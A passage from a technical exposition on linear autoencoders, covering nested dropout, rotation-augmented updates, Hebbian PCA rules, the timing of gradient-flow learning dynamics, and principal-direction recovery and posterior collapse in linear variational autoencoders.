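Rippel, Gelbart and Adams had earlier obtained an ordering without a penalty in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014). They wanted codes that could be cut short after training, for example to send an image at lower quality over a slow connection. Ordinary dropout switches hidden units off independently, but nested dropout draws a random number b between 1 and k at each training step and switches off every unit after the b-th. Unit 1 is therefore always on, and unit k is on least often. They drew b from a geometric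 distribution, in which each value is less likely than the one before by a constant factor.

If L_b is the error with only the first b units, the expected loss is the average of L₁, …, L_k, weighted by the probability of each b. PCA weights minimise all of these errors, so every other optimum must too, provided that every b has a nonzero probability. The first unit alone must therefore produce the projection u₁u₁ᵀ, and the first two together must produce u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ, so the second unit must contribute u₂u₂ᵀ. By the same argument, each later unit i must contribute uᵢuᵢᵀ. Only the scale of each unit remains free, since its encoder weights can double if its decoder weights halve.

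Rippel and colleagues proved that every optimum of nested dropout is also an optimum of the ordinary autoencoder, so ordering the units does not increase reconstruction error, whereas penalties shrink the reconstruction. Rippel and colleagues also proved that requiring orthonormal weights makes the solution exactly PCA.

Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, dropped the random draw and simply added up the errors:

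L₁ + L₂ + … + L_k

For the box, PCA weights give 5 + 1 = 6. The sum-and-difference weights give 7.5 + 1 = 8.5, because their first unit captures a variance of only 6.5. Bao and colleagues, working at the same time, studied the version with arbitrary weights on the errors and called it deterministic nested dropout. They point out that randomness prevents the original method from converging to the exact principal subspace.

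If no column of the decoder is zero, every critical point of the new loss is also a critical point of the plain loss. The new loss turns the unwanted minima, where the units are mixed, into saddles, and Oftadeh and colleagues proved that all the remaining local minima are global. It also takes about as much computation as the plain loss. Units i and j are both on in k + 1 − max(i, j) of the k errors, so the sum reduces to one expression with these counts as fixed weights, and the network doesn't have to be run k times.

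In Oftadeh and colleagues' experiment on synthetic data, the decoder's columns eventually matched all the principal directions in the correct order when trained with the new loss, while training with the plain loss recovered none. Most of the directions appeared quickly, but the last few took many more iterations, which the researchers attribute to eigenvalues that were close together. On MNIST with 100 hidden units, they reconstructed digits from only the first ten. The reconstructions were much better with the new loss, because those ten units held the ten most important directions.

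### Why alignment is slow

When Bao and colleagues trained with unequal penalties, the network found the principal subspace quickly, and then the hidden units rotated very slowly towards the individual principal directions. The rotation is slow because the loss surface near the minimum resembles a narrow curved valley, steep in the directions that rescale the weights and almost flat in the directions that rotate them.

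In the box's example, with penalties of 1 and 2, the curvature (the second derivative of the loss with respect to distance in weight space) is 32 for rescaling the first unit and 0.56 for rotating the two units. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its steps are too large for the steepest direction. With a step size of 1/32, each step closes less than 2% of the remaining gap in the shallowest direction.

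It is hard to tell from the loss that the units are still mixed. In the same example, rotating the two units 45° away from the principal directions raises the penalised loss only from 5.89 to 6.28 and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged.

The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number, and the number of steps that gradient descent needs is roughly proportional to it. Bao and colleagues derived lower bounds on the condition number at the minimum. For unequal penalties it is at least

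2(k − 1)(λ₁ − λ_k) [(λ₂ − λ_k) + … + (λ_{k−1} − λ_k)] / (λ₁λ_k)

and for deterministic nested dropout it is at least

8λ₁(k − 1)² / (λ₁ − λ_k)

Suppose k = 10 and the first ten eigenvalues are 10, 9, …, 1. In the first bound, the bracket is 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36, so the bound is 2 × 9 × 9 × 36/10, or about 583. The second bound is 8 × 10 × 81/9 = 720. With k = 20 and eigenvalues from 20 down to 1, the first bound rises to about 6,173 and the second to 3,040.

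The problem gets worse as the number of units, k, grows. All k penalty strengths must fit between 0 and λ_k, so neighbouring strengths become more similar and the penalty does less to separate the units. In nested dropout, the units similarly share a total probability of 1. Two units differ only in how often they are on, and with many units these differences must be small.

The bounds are optimistic because they assume the best possible penalty strengths or probabilities, and choosing those requires knowing the eigenvalues in advance. Even then, the strengths that work best near the minimum may not work best earlier in training. Bao and colleagues computed the ideal strengths for MNIST with k = 20 and found that they significantly slowed the initial phase of training.

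### Rotating the code directly

Once a linear autoencoder has found the principal subspace, ordinary linear algebra can finish the job almost immediately, because it only has to run PCA on k numbers per example. Bao and colleagues asked whether an update similar to gradient descent could be comparably efficient. Their rotation-augmented gradient adds a small rotation of the hidden units to each step:

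W1 ← (I + ηA)W1 − ηG₁

W2 ← W2(I − ηA) − ηG₂

Here η is the step size, and G₁ and G₂ are the gradients of the plain loss (halved to simplify the formulas below). The k × k matrix A has zeros on its diagonal. Above the diagonal, its entry in row i and column j is half the covariance between code units i and j, and below the diagonal it is minus half that covariance.

In the sum-and-difference code for the box, the two units have covariance (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. The rotation therefore adds 1.25η times the second unit's encoder weights to the first unit's, and subtracts 1.25η times the first unit's from the second's. The first unit turns towards x₁ and gains variance, while the second turns towards x₂ and loses it. The rotation stops when the units are uncorrelated, which happens when they align with the principal directions.

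The rotation doesn't interfere with learning the subspace. In the product W2(I − ηA)(I + ηA)W1, the terms proportional to η cancel, so for small steps the rotation has almost no effect on W or on the reconstruction error. The rotation's strength also doesn't depend on small differences between penalties. But close to the solution, the remaining correlations shrink at a rate proportional to the smallest gap between the first k eigenvalues, so directions with nearly equal variances are still slow to separate. This update isn't the gradient of any loss function, but Bao and colleagues proved that, once the network has found the subspace and has orthonormal weights, the continuous-time version of the rotation converges to axis-aligned solutions, and that the correctly ordered ones are stable.

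The method is related to much older rules for learning principal components one example at a time. In 1982, Erkki Oja proposed the following rule for a single linear neuron with weights w and output y = wᵀx:

w ← w + η(yx − y²w)

The first term is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens a connection when its input and the neuron's output are active together. The second keeps the weights from growing without limit. Averaged over the data, the change in w is proportional to (I − wwᵀ)Σw, which is zero when w is an eigenvector of Σ with length 1. Of these eigenvectors, only the first principal direction is stable.

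Kunin and colleagues identify Oja's rule with gradient descent on a linear autoencoder that has one hidden unit and tied weights. More precisely, Oja's rule is the decoder's part of that gradient update. The encoder's part is proportional to 1 − ‖w‖², where w is the weight vector, so it vanishes once w has length 1.

A single neuron finds only one direction. To extract several, as Möller (2020), in *Derivation of Symmetric PCA Learning Rules from a Novel Objective Function*, explains, hierarchical rules can use deflation, which means removing the directions already found from the data before looking for the next. In 1989, Sanger published a rule of this type, the generalised Hebbian algorithm, and proved that it converges to the eigenvectors with probability one. If w_j holds the weights of unit j and y_j is its output, the rule for unit i is

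w_i ← w_i + ηy_i(x − y₁w₁ − … − y_iw_i)

The first unit follows Oja's rule. Each later unit applies the same rule to the input minus the reconstruction from all earlier units. Sanger noted that this is closely related to training a network to reproduce its input, and showed that each connection can update using only local information.

With tied weights, the rotation-augmented update of the decoder equals Sanger's update minus an extra term. For unit i, this term is half the sum of y_iy_jw_j over all other units j. It reduces the correlations between units. It also makes the update the sum of a reconstruction gradient and a pure rotation, whereas Sanger's rule changes the reconstruction while it orders the units.

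Bao and colleagues compared the methods on the 60,000 MNIST training images with k = 20, tuning each method's learning rate for the fastest alignment. For each principal direction, they found the closest decoder column and calculated one minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two. The average of these values is zero for perfect alignment and 0.5 for the sum-and-difference code. As expected, the network with a uniform penalty never aligned. Under gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, unequal penalties aligned the units especially slowly, and the rotation-augmented update was faster. Adam sped up the penalised networks and a linear variational autoencoder, which can learn the same directions in a different way. However, Adam can't be applied directly to the rotation-augmented update. Training on batches of 1,000 or 100 images gave similar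 results.

The differences were larger on synthetic data with 5,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, where k ranged from 2 to 500. The data matrix had equally spaced singular values, although the paper gives their range as 1 to 1,000 in the main text and 1 to 100 in the appendix. Bao and colleagues counted the epochs each method took to reach an alignment score of 0.3, with a limit of 50,000. This target is lenient, since a network meets it even if every direction is about 33° away from its nearest column. With momentum, both unequal penalties and deterministic nested dropout scaled worse with k than the rotation-augmented update. Adam made them faster, but at large k neither reached the target within the limit.

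## In what order, and how fast, are the directions learned?

A fully trained linear autoencoder without a penalty reproduces every direction it has learned equally well, so its end-to-end map does not distinguish the individual axes. Partway through training, the map does distinguish them, because the network learns directions with more variance sooner. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training equations for starting weights that already line up with the data. Its main text covers networks that predict separate targets from whitened inputs, which have variance 1 in every direction, and an appendix extends the method to unwhitened inputs such as an autoencoder's.

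### A quantity that training never changes

Saxe and colleagues use a time constant τ, the reciprocal of the learning rate. If we also halve the loss, gradient flow is

τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(I − W2W1)Σ

τ dW2/dt = (I − W2W1)ΣW1ᵀ

(Halving the loss turns the factor of 4 in the earlier equation for the miniature network into a 2.)

Multiply the first equation on the right by W1ᵀ and the second on the left by W2ᵀ. The right-hand sides are now the same, so (dW1/dt)W1ᵀ = W2ᵀ(dW2/dt). Adding each side to its own transpose shows that W1W1ᵀ and W2ᵀW2 change at the same rate. Their difference, the k × k matrix

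W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ

therefore keeps its starting value throughout training. Call it the imbalance. Each diagonal entry is the squared size of one hidden unit's outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights. With finite steps the imbalance drifts, but each step changes it only by an amount proportional to the square of the step size.

The imbalance largely determines which of the equivalent minima the network reaches. At a minimum, W2 = U_kC and W1 = C⁻¹U_kᵀ, so the imbalance equals CᵀC − (CᵀC)⁻¹. This equation has exactly one positive definite solution for CᵀC, so the starting weights fix C up to a rotation or reflection. If the imbalance starts at zero, then CᵀC = I and C is orthogonal. Small random weights have an imbalance near zero, and Saxe and colleagues note that an autoencoder trained from them ends up with a nearly orthogonal C.

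The code h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = −x₁ + 2x₂ from the earlier counterexample has an imbalance with rows (3, 6) and (6, −3), so gradient flow from small weights can't reach it. The sum-and-difference code has zero imbalance, so a small start can come very close to it. Starting small also makes distances between codes less arbitrary than they are across the full set of minima. An orthogonal C preserves distances within the principal subspace, so two networks that start small give nearly the same nearest neighbours, even though their hidden units differ.

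### One equation per direction

For each principal direction u_i, let a_i = W1u_i be its code, and let b_i = W2ᵀu_i be the hidden units' weights on the output along u_i. Both are lists of k numbers. Their dot product w_i measures how strongly the network reproduces u_i, and it goes from 0 to 1 as the network learns that direction.

In general, the equations for different directions interact. Saxe and colleagues removed the interaction by choosing starting weights for which a_i and b_i both point along a unit vector r_i, with the vectors r_i for different directions perpendicular to each other. If the weights have this form, so do both gradients, and the weights keep the form for the rest of training. Writing a_i and b_i now for the lengths along r_i, each direction follows its own pair of equations:

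τ da_i/dt = λ_i b_i(1 − a_i b_i) and τ db_i/dt = λ_i a_i(1 − a_i b_i)

With balanced weights of the same sign a_i = b_i, and the strength w_i = a_i² satisfies

τ dw_i/dt = 2λ_i w_i(1 − w_i)

Dividing by w_i(1 − w_i) and integrating shows that ln(w_i/(1 − w_i)) rises at the constant rate 2λ_i/τ. From a starting strength w₀, the solution is

w_i(t) = w₀ / (w₀ + (1 − w₀)e^(−2λ_i t/τ))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the miniature network. It starts slowly because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, which are still small. The strength grows exponentially until it is no longer small, and then the remaining gap to 1 shrinks exponentially. Setting w_i = 1/2 gives the half-learning time:

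t_half = (τ/2λ_i) ln((1 − w₀)/w₀)

For the box with k = 3 and w₀ = 0.01, the logarithm is 4.595, and the half-learning times are about 0.26τ, 0.57τ and 2.30τ:

| Time | Direction 1 (variance 9) | Direction 2 (variance 4) | Direction 3 (variance 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 13.72 |
| 0.26τ | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 6.66 |
| 0.57τ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 1.94 |
| 2.30τ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

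(The losses are on the original scale, before halving.)

A smaller starting strength w₀ spreads out the times at which the directions are learned. Each direction takes about 2.2τ/λ_i to go from 10% to 90% strength regardless of w₀, but the time it takes to reach 10% grows with ln(1/w₀). With w₀ at one in a million, directions 1, 2 and 3 reach half strength at 0.77τ, 1.73τ and 6.91τ. The loss is then 4.88 at 1.2τ, close to the 5 at the saddle that keeps only direction 1, and 0.99 at 4τ, close to the 1 at the saddle that keeps only directions 1 and 2.

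Halfway through training, the individual axes are therefore easy to find. At 0.57τ, the eigenvalues of W are about 1.00, 0.50 and 0.03. Because these differ, the eigenvectors of W are the principal directions, even if we tilt the box. The strengths also give the variances, since ln(w_i/(1 − w_i)) has risen by 2λ_i t/τ. But as training continues, all three eigenvalues approach 1 and W approaches the identity, for which every direction is an eigenvector. With k = 2, the same happens within the principal subspace. The penalties in the previous section permanently preserve some difference between the strengths, although Bao and colleagues found that the hidden units then rotate towards the axes very slowly.

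The hidden units are no easier to interpret halfway through training than at the end. The vectors r_i stay fixed, so each unit mixes several principal directions throughout, unless the r_i happen to lie along the coordinate axes of the hidden layer.

The loss of distinct axes is specific to reconstruction. In the whitened prediction tasks that Saxe and colleagues studied, each direction's final strength equals the size of its input–output correlation, so directions with different correlations remain distinguishable after training.

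### Steps, and steps of finite size

A single matrix W trained without factorisation also learns high-variance directions faster, but it starts learning all of them at once. If W starts at zero, its strength along direction i at time t is 1 − e^(−λ_i t/τ). When direction 2 of the box reaches 50%, direction 1 is at 79% and direction 3 is at 16%. The long waits in the factorised case come from multiplying two matrices that start small.

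Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019) proved a limit version of this contrast in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*. Suppose every direction starts with strength e^(−δ) in each layer, and measure time in units of δτ. As δ grows, the S-shaped curves converge to steps, and direction i jumps from 0 to 1 at time 1/λ_i. For the box, the jumps come at 1/9, 1/4 and 1. Between jumps, W is the best map of its rank, so stopping training then gives the same result as PCA with fewer components. The theorem requires the input covariance and the input–target correlation to share their principal directions, at least approximately, but it doesn't require whitened inputs. In an autoencoder, the two share their principal directions exactly.

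Gidel and colleagues point out that one can give an autoencoder an aligned start without knowing anything about the data. If there is no bottleneck, one can set both matrices to the same small multiple of the identity, which is aligned with any set of perpendicular axes.

They state the result for starting weights mixed by any invertible matrix, but the conserved imbalance shows that the formula holds only when the matrix is orthogonal. For example, with one input, one hidden unit, and starting weights of 0.2 and 0.05, their formula keeps the ratio of the weights at 4 and ends with weights of 2 and 0.5. This would raise the difference of their squares from 0.0375 to 3.75. Gradient flow keeps that difference at 0.0375, so the weights finish almost equal.

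Real training takes finite steps, and the usual argument that gradient descent stays close to gradient flow works only up to a fixed time. Here the waits become arbitrarily long as the starting weights shrink. Gidel and colleagues got around this by bounding each direction's strength directly, and proved that the directions still appear in sequence if the step size η is below 1/(2λ₁) and, for each pair of neighbouring eigenvalues, below both

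2(λ_i − λ_{i+1})/λ_i² and (λ_i − λ_{i+1})/(2λ_{i+1}²)

For the box, the tightest of these limits is 1/18. If the second eigenvalue were 8.9 instead of 4, the tightest limit would be about 0.0006. These conditions are sufficient, so larger step sizes may also work. With η = 0.01 and w₀ = 0.01, iterating the update for the box gives half-learning after about 26, 58 and 230 steps. The gradient-flow predictions are 25.5, 57.4 and 229.8.

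One experiment used 1,000 points in 20 dimensions, generated from five latent variables plus a little noise. During training, the sum of the singular values of the two-layer autoencoder's end-to-end map rose almost in steps, one for each component, while the sum for a single matrix rose smoothly. The two-layer run used the aligned updates, so it tests the effect of finite update steps but not of random starting weights.

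The limit on the step size also makes low-variance directions slow to learn. At the largest step the theorem allows for the first direction, 1/(2λ₁), direction i is half-learned after about (λ₁/λ_i) ln(1/w₀) steps. A direction with a thousandth of the largest variance needs roughly 4,600 steps from w₀ = 0.01, and the loss hardly changes during most of them. Unlearned low-variance directions may partly explain the gap between Bourlard and Kabil's linear autoencoder and PCA on speech features.

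### What changes from a random start

Random weights are not aligned with anything, so the formula above needs a justification before it applies to ordinary training. Small weights provide most of one. While W is close to zero, the equations for the lists a_i and b_i are approximately

τ da_i/dt = λ_i b_i and τ db_i/dt = λ_i a_i

The sum a_i + b_i grows as e^(λ_i t/τ), and the difference a_i − b_i shrinks at the same rate. The encoder and decoder weights for each direction therefore become nearly equal even if they start out unequal.

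The directions also separate. The part of W that sends u_j to u_i has size b_i·a_j, which grows as e^((λ_i + λ_j)t/τ). In the box, the strength of direction 1 grows as e^(18t/τ), while the terms that mix it with direction 2 grow as e^(13t/τ). The mixing therefore shrinks relative to that strength as e^(−5t/τ), at a rate set by the gap λ₁ − λ₂. With a smaller w₀, direction 1 takes longer to become half learned, so the relative mixing shrinks further by then. At the half-learning times given by the aligned formula, the factor e^(−5t/τ) is 0.28 for w₀ = 0.01 and 0.02 for w₀ = 10⁻⁶.

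*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyses this effect without the small-weight approximation. The decoder starts at zero, and the encoder starts as a small multiple of a random matrix with perpendicular rows. As the starting scale goes to zero, the directions of W line up with the target's within a fixed time, while the loss stays at its initial value. The strengths rise only later, largest first, at times proportional to the logarithm of the inverse scale. Simulations with 500 inputs matched the predicted curves for both stages. However, the theorem assumes whitened inputs, which give an autoencoder equal variances and therefore no order of learning to explain. The result supports the same mechanism in autoencoders with unequal variances, but it doesn't prove the timing for them.

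Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on a network with 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features, starting from small random weights. The simulated curves closely followed the predicted ones, as did those of a network with nonlinear hidden units, though competition between directions delayed learning somewhat.

With a bottleneck, this competition is useful. Suppose the network has learned direction 1, which now takes up the vector r₁ in the hidden layer. If x and y are the small components of a₂ and b₂ along r₁, then

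τ dx/dt = λ₂(y − x) and τ dy/dt = λ₂x − λ₁y

When λ₁ is larger than λ₂, x and y decay to zero, and the rest of a₂ and b₂ grows in the hidden layer's remaining dimensions. If the network had learned the direction with less variance first, x and y would instead grow until the direction with more variance replaced it. An exactly aligned start sets x and y to zero, so this correction doesn't happen. For example, a two-unit network for the box that starts aligned with directions 1 and 3 learns those two and stays at the saddle with loss 4.

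So when the starting weights are small and the eigenvalues well separated, the learning curves are still roughly S-shaped and the largest-first order still roughly holds. The exact times change because random weights give each direction a different starting strength, which can even reverse the order. For example, in an aligned network where direction 1 of the box starts at 0.001 and direction 2 at 0.05, direction 2 is half learned at 0.37τ and direction 1 at 0.38τ.

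The aligned formula also omits the delay caused by nearly equal eigenvalues, because it makes the time to learn direction 2 depend only on λ₂. From a random start with k = 2, the network must also remove what it has picked up of direction 3. Applying the pair of equations above to directions 2 and 3 gives the rate. The slower part of this leftover shrinks at a rate of 0.70/τ for eigenvalues 4 and 1, but only 0.05/τ for 4 and 3.9. Golikov and colleagues find an extreme version in tied networks with few hidden units and Gaussian data, where many eigenvalues are close to the largest. After the hidden units reach their final lengths, the gap between the training loss and its limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

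### Exact solutions for other starting weights

Exact solutions don't always require the initial weights to be aligned with the data. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* traces the first exact solution to Fukumizu in 1998, who assumed balanced weights but not alignment. If the inputs are also whitened, W1ᵀW1, W2W2ᵀ and W follow a matrix equation with a known solution.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (*From Lazy to Rich*, 2024) extended the solution to networks without a bottleneck whose imbalance is any multiple cI of the identity. When the weights start aligned and c is near zero, they recover the S-shaped curves. They associate these curves with the "rich" regime, in which the hidden representation changes to fit the task. When |c| is large, learning is exponential and every direction is learned at the same rate, |c|/τ. This is the "lazy" regime, in which the larger of the two matrices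 barely changes relative to its size.

The rates are equal only because the inputs are whitened. For an autoencoder with an aligned start and imbalance c, the two equations for a_i and b_i combine into

τ dw_i/dt = λ_i √(c² + 4w_i²) (1 − w_i)

When the imbalance |c| is large, each direction approaches 1 at a rate of about |c|λ_i/τ. In an autoencoder, high-variance directions are still learned faster, but there is no initial plateau, even if W starts at zero. The curves overlap as they do for a single matrix.

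Martin and colleagues use the same kind of imbalance but allow a bottleneck. Starting from a random encoder, they obtain the pairwise products of the weights at every time during training. Their inputs are again whitened. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) says that exact solutions are generally intractable when input variances are unequal, and that an earlier two-phase analysis of that case relied on a linear approximation at the start of training.

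Very wide hidden layers are an exception, at least with tied weights. In the wide-layer limit of Golikov and colleagues, averaging over many random units makes W1ᵀW1 close to a multiple of the identity. A random start is then effectively aligned with every data set, even if the starting strength is not small.

### Does training always get there?

For a network with separate encoder and decoder, *Learning deep linear neural networks* proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost all starting weights, including large ones, if Σ is invertible. The loss never rises, so W stays bounded, and the constant imbalance prevents one weight matrix from growing without limit while the other shrinks. The weights therefore converge to a single critical point. This point is almost never a saddle, because every saddle of such a network has a direction of negative curvature. The proof does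 not bound how long training takes.

"Almost all" excludes exactly balanced weights, which have probability zero under ordinary random initialization. With these weights, the rank of W can't increase during training, so a balanced network that starts with rank 1 never learns two directions. The rank can also fall. In a network with one input and one hidden unit, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 move towards zero at the same rate and converge to the saddle there. With weights of 0.5 and −0.4, the imbalance isn't zero, so they can't both reach zero. The smaller weight changes sign, and training succeeds.

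For tied weights with orthonormal rows, gradient flow follows a multi-unit version of Oja's rule. *Learning deep linear neural networks* shows that the flow converges exponentially, and that it finds the principal subspace if and only if the k × k matrix W1U_k is invertible at the start. With one hidden unit, the starting weights must not be exactly perpendicular to the first principal direction.

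Large tied weights can fail even from a random start. Golikov and colleagues worked out the conditions for networks with far fewer hidden units than inputs. Let κ be the starting squared length of each hidden unit's weights. The gradient flow contains a term proportional to (2 − κ)W1Σ, so when κ is above 2, training at first reduces the weights on high-variance directions fastest. The weights eventually recover unless too many directions have no variance at all. If a fraction f of the eigenvalues is zero, the units get trapped among those directions when

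κ > 2 and κ²f²/(κ − 1) > 4

With half the eigenvalues at zero, this happens when κ exceeds about 14.9. If none are zero, no finite κ traps the units in this limit, but with a start above 2 they still move towards the low-variance directions first.

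## What does a linear variational autoencoder recover?

Unequal penalties can stop the hidden units from mixing the principal directions. Adding noise to the code can also do this, if the network learns how much noise to add to each unit. The variational autoencoder (VAE) uses this kind of noise. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the VAE in 2013 as a generative model, so it can produce new data as well as compress existing data.

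### A noisy code and a prior

In the linear version, the encoder computes W1x and then adds independent Gaussian noise to each hidden unit, with variance D_i for unit i. The decoder multiplies the noisy code z by W2 to get the mean of a Gaussian distribution over outputs, with variance v in every direction. The model also has a prior, a standard Gaussian distribution over codes that does not depend on the input. To generate a new example, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

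Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which has two terms. The reconstruction term is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the input. The prior term, which counts against it, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the noisy code for that input and the prior. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a linear model, maximising the ELBO means minimising

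(1/2v)[L(W1, W2) + Σ D_i‖w_i‖²] + (d/2) ln(2πv) + ½ Σ (m_i + D_i − 1 − ln D_i)

Here both sums run over the hidden units, w_i is column i of the decoder, and m_i is the average squared value of unit i before the noise. The bracket contains the noise-free reconstruction loss and the extra error due to noise in the code, which increases with the size of the decoder columns. Shrinking the decoder and enlarging the code would reduce this extra error but increase m_i. Less noise would also reduce it, but −ln D_i would then grow.

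### Probabilistic PCA

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data under probabilistic PCA, which Tipping (1999) developed with Christopher Bishop. In this model, each example is W2z plus noise of variance v in every direction, where the latent variables z follow the standard Gaussian prior. The data then have covariance C = W2W2ᵀ + vI, and the average log-likelihood is

−½[d ln 2π + ln det C + tr(C⁻¹Σ)]

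It is highest when

v = (λ_{k+1} + … + λ_d)/(d − k) and W2 = U_k(Λ_k − vI)^{1/2}R

where Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of the first k eigenvalues and R is any orthogonal k × k matrix. The noise variance is the average variance of the directions that the model leaves out. Each kept direction has variance λ_i in the data, of which the noise already accounts for v, so the decoder has to supply λ_i − v.

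For the box with k = 2, the best v is 1. With R = I, the decoder's columns lie along the first two axes and have lengths √8 and √3. The model's covariance then has 8 + 1, 3 + 1 and 1 on its diagonal, which matches the data exactly. (The box is not Gaussian, but the likelihood depends on the data only through Σ.)

The likelihood cannot determine R because W2W2ᵀ is the same for every R. A single latent variable can therefore mix several directions, as it can under the sum penalty.

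### Why the noisy code fixes the axes

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved that a linear VAE does not have this ambiguity. Their proof compares the encoder with the posterior, which is the exact distribution of z given x under the model. In probabilistic PCA the posterior is Gaussian, with

mean M⁻¹W2ᵀx and covariance vM⁻¹, where M = W2ᵀW2 + vI

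The log-likelihood exceeds the ELBO by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the model's posterior over the latent variables. The ELBO therefore equals the maximum log-likelihood only if the decoder is a maximum-likelihood solution and the encoder matches the posterior exactly.

The encoder adds independent noise to each unit, so it can match the posterior only if M is diagonal, which requires the decoder's columns to be perpendicular. When R = I, the columns are perpendicular and M = Λ_k. The encoder W1 = Λ_k⁻¹W2ᵀ with noise variances D_i = v/λ_i then matches the posterior exactly, so the best ELBO equals the best likelihood. At any other optimum, Rᵀ(Λ_k − vI)R must also be diagonal. If the first k eigenvalues are all different, this is possible only if R reorders the units or flips their signs. Each decoder column is therefore a principal direction multiplied by √(λ_i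 − v).

Training can leave the units in any order because swapping two of them, together with their noise variances, doesn't change the objective. Lucas and colleagues recover the order by sorting the decoder's columns by length.

For the box, the noise variances are 1/9 and 1/4, and the end-to-end map scales the two directions by 8/9 and 3/4. Rotating the units by 45° leaves the likelihood unchanged but makes the posterior correlation between the two latent variables −0.38. Independent noise cannot reproduce this correlation, so the objective rises from 6.05 to 6.13. The increase is small, so the objective penalizes misalignment only weakly.

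If all the noise variances were fixed and equal, independence alone would not determine the axes, because the noise would look the same after any rotation of the units. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (Dang, Tran and colleagues, 2023) derives the optimum for arbitrary fixed variances. If the fixed variances are all different, they determine both the axes and their order, with the least noisy unit encoding the first principal direction. Learned variances determine the axes but not their order.

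### When a latent variable goes unused

VAEs often undergo posterior collapse, in which the encoder's distribution for some latent variables exactly or nearly matches the prior for every input. These variables carry little or no information about the data. In the linear model, a collapsed variable has a zero encoder row, a zero decoder column and noise variance 1.

Whether training can revive such a unit depends on v. Suppose one decoder column is zero, and change it to εu_j, where u_j is a principal direction that the model has not yet captured. The model's variance along u_j rises from v to v + ε², and the average log-likelihood changes by approximately

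ε²(λ_j − v)/(2v²)

The change is positive only if λ_j is larger than v. If v is larger than every missing eigenvalue, the zero column is stable, because the model already assigns more variance to those directions than the data have.

For example, suppose a model of the box has captured only direction 1. Direction 2 has variance 4, so adding it lowers the likelihood if v is fixed at 5 and raises it if v is fixed at 2.

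Learning v removes the trap. Once the model has captured direction 1, the best v is the average of the remaining variances, (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. This is below 4, so the empty column starts to grow along direction 2, and v can then fall to 1. The same argument works for any data, since the largest remaining eigenvalue is above the average of those remaining unless they are all equal.

In the linear model, the collapsed solutions that Lucas and colleagues call local maxima at a fixed v are also global maxima. This is because a local maximum cannot leave a column empty while a missing direction has variance above v, and it cannot keep a direction in place of one with more variance. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves the corresponding result for total collapse: when the code noise is fixed at the prior's variance, zero weights are either a saddle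 or a global optimum.

### Does the prior term cause collapse?

Most earlier work attributed posterior collapse to the prior term, because that term rewards codes that look like the prior. Lucas and colleagues tested this explanation in the linear VAE and proved that the ELBO has no local maxima that the likelihood lacks.

At any critical point of the ELBO, the encoder has the correct posterior mean, and the noise variances are D_i = v/M_ii. The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is then

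½[ln(M₁₁M₂₂…M_kk) − ln det M]

The gap is zero if the decoder's columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. Suppose the columns of units i and j are not perpendicular, so M_ij is not zero. Rotating these two units leaves the likelihood, det M and M_iiM_jj − M_ij² unchanged. A small rotation in the right direction reduces M_ij², so it also reduces M_iiM_jj and narrows the gap. The ELBO therefore rises, so the original point was not a local maximum.

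If the columns are already perpendicular, the ELBO equals the likelihood. Any remaining improvement in the likelihood comes from filling an empty column or turning a kept direction towards one with more variance. Both changes can keep the columns perpendicular, so they also raise the ELBO.

In agreement with the theory, linear VAEs trained on 1,000 MNIST images reached a final ELBO almost indistinguishable from the maximum likelihood of probabilistic PCA across a range of hidden-layer widths. Lucas and colleagues also fixed v at the best value for a width of 50 and evaluated the maximum-likelihood decoders for other widths. The likelihood rose as the width increased from 50 to about 200, then fell.

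The theorem shows that collapse does not require a powerful decoder, an inexact posterior or an approximate objective. It does not rule out the prior as a cause, because probabilistic PCA contains the same prior. The prior's effect is clearest in the β-VAE, which multiplies the prior term by a constant β. With β = 0 and the code noise reduced to zero, the model becomes an ordinary autoencoder, and leaving a useful unit empty does not improve its objective.

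Wang and Ziyin give the exact condition for an autoencoder with a fixed v. At the optimum, principal direction i is lost if and only if

βv ≥ λ_i

If there are enough units, every direction with variance above βv survives, with a decoder column of length √(λ_i − βv) and code noise of variance βv/λ_i. The variance of the prior makes no difference, because the network can rescale its code to compensate. For the box with k = 2:

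| βv | Decoder column lengths | Code noise variances | Strengths in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 and 1.73 | 0.11 and 0.25 | 0.89 and 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.65 and 1.41 | 0.22 and 0.50 | 0.78 and 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.00 and 0 | 0.56 and 1 | 0.44 and 0 |
| 9 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The strengths are the same as under the sum penalty with α = βv, including the threshold below which a direction vanishes.

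The optimal weights depend on β and v only through their product βv, so raising β with v fixed has the same effect on them as raising v. Lucas and colleagues point out that adjusting the learning rate can make the gradient updates match too. Lowering β to prevent collapse is therefore equivalent to assuming less observation noise. Changing v instead keeps the ELBO a bound on the likelihood, so it can still be used to compare models.

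Wang and Ziyin attribute collapse to competition between reconstruction and the penalty on the mean of the code, which is the m_i part of the prior term. To see how the competition works, hold all the code noise variances at 1 and give an unused unit a small encoder weight a and decoder weight b along direction i. The objective changes by approximately

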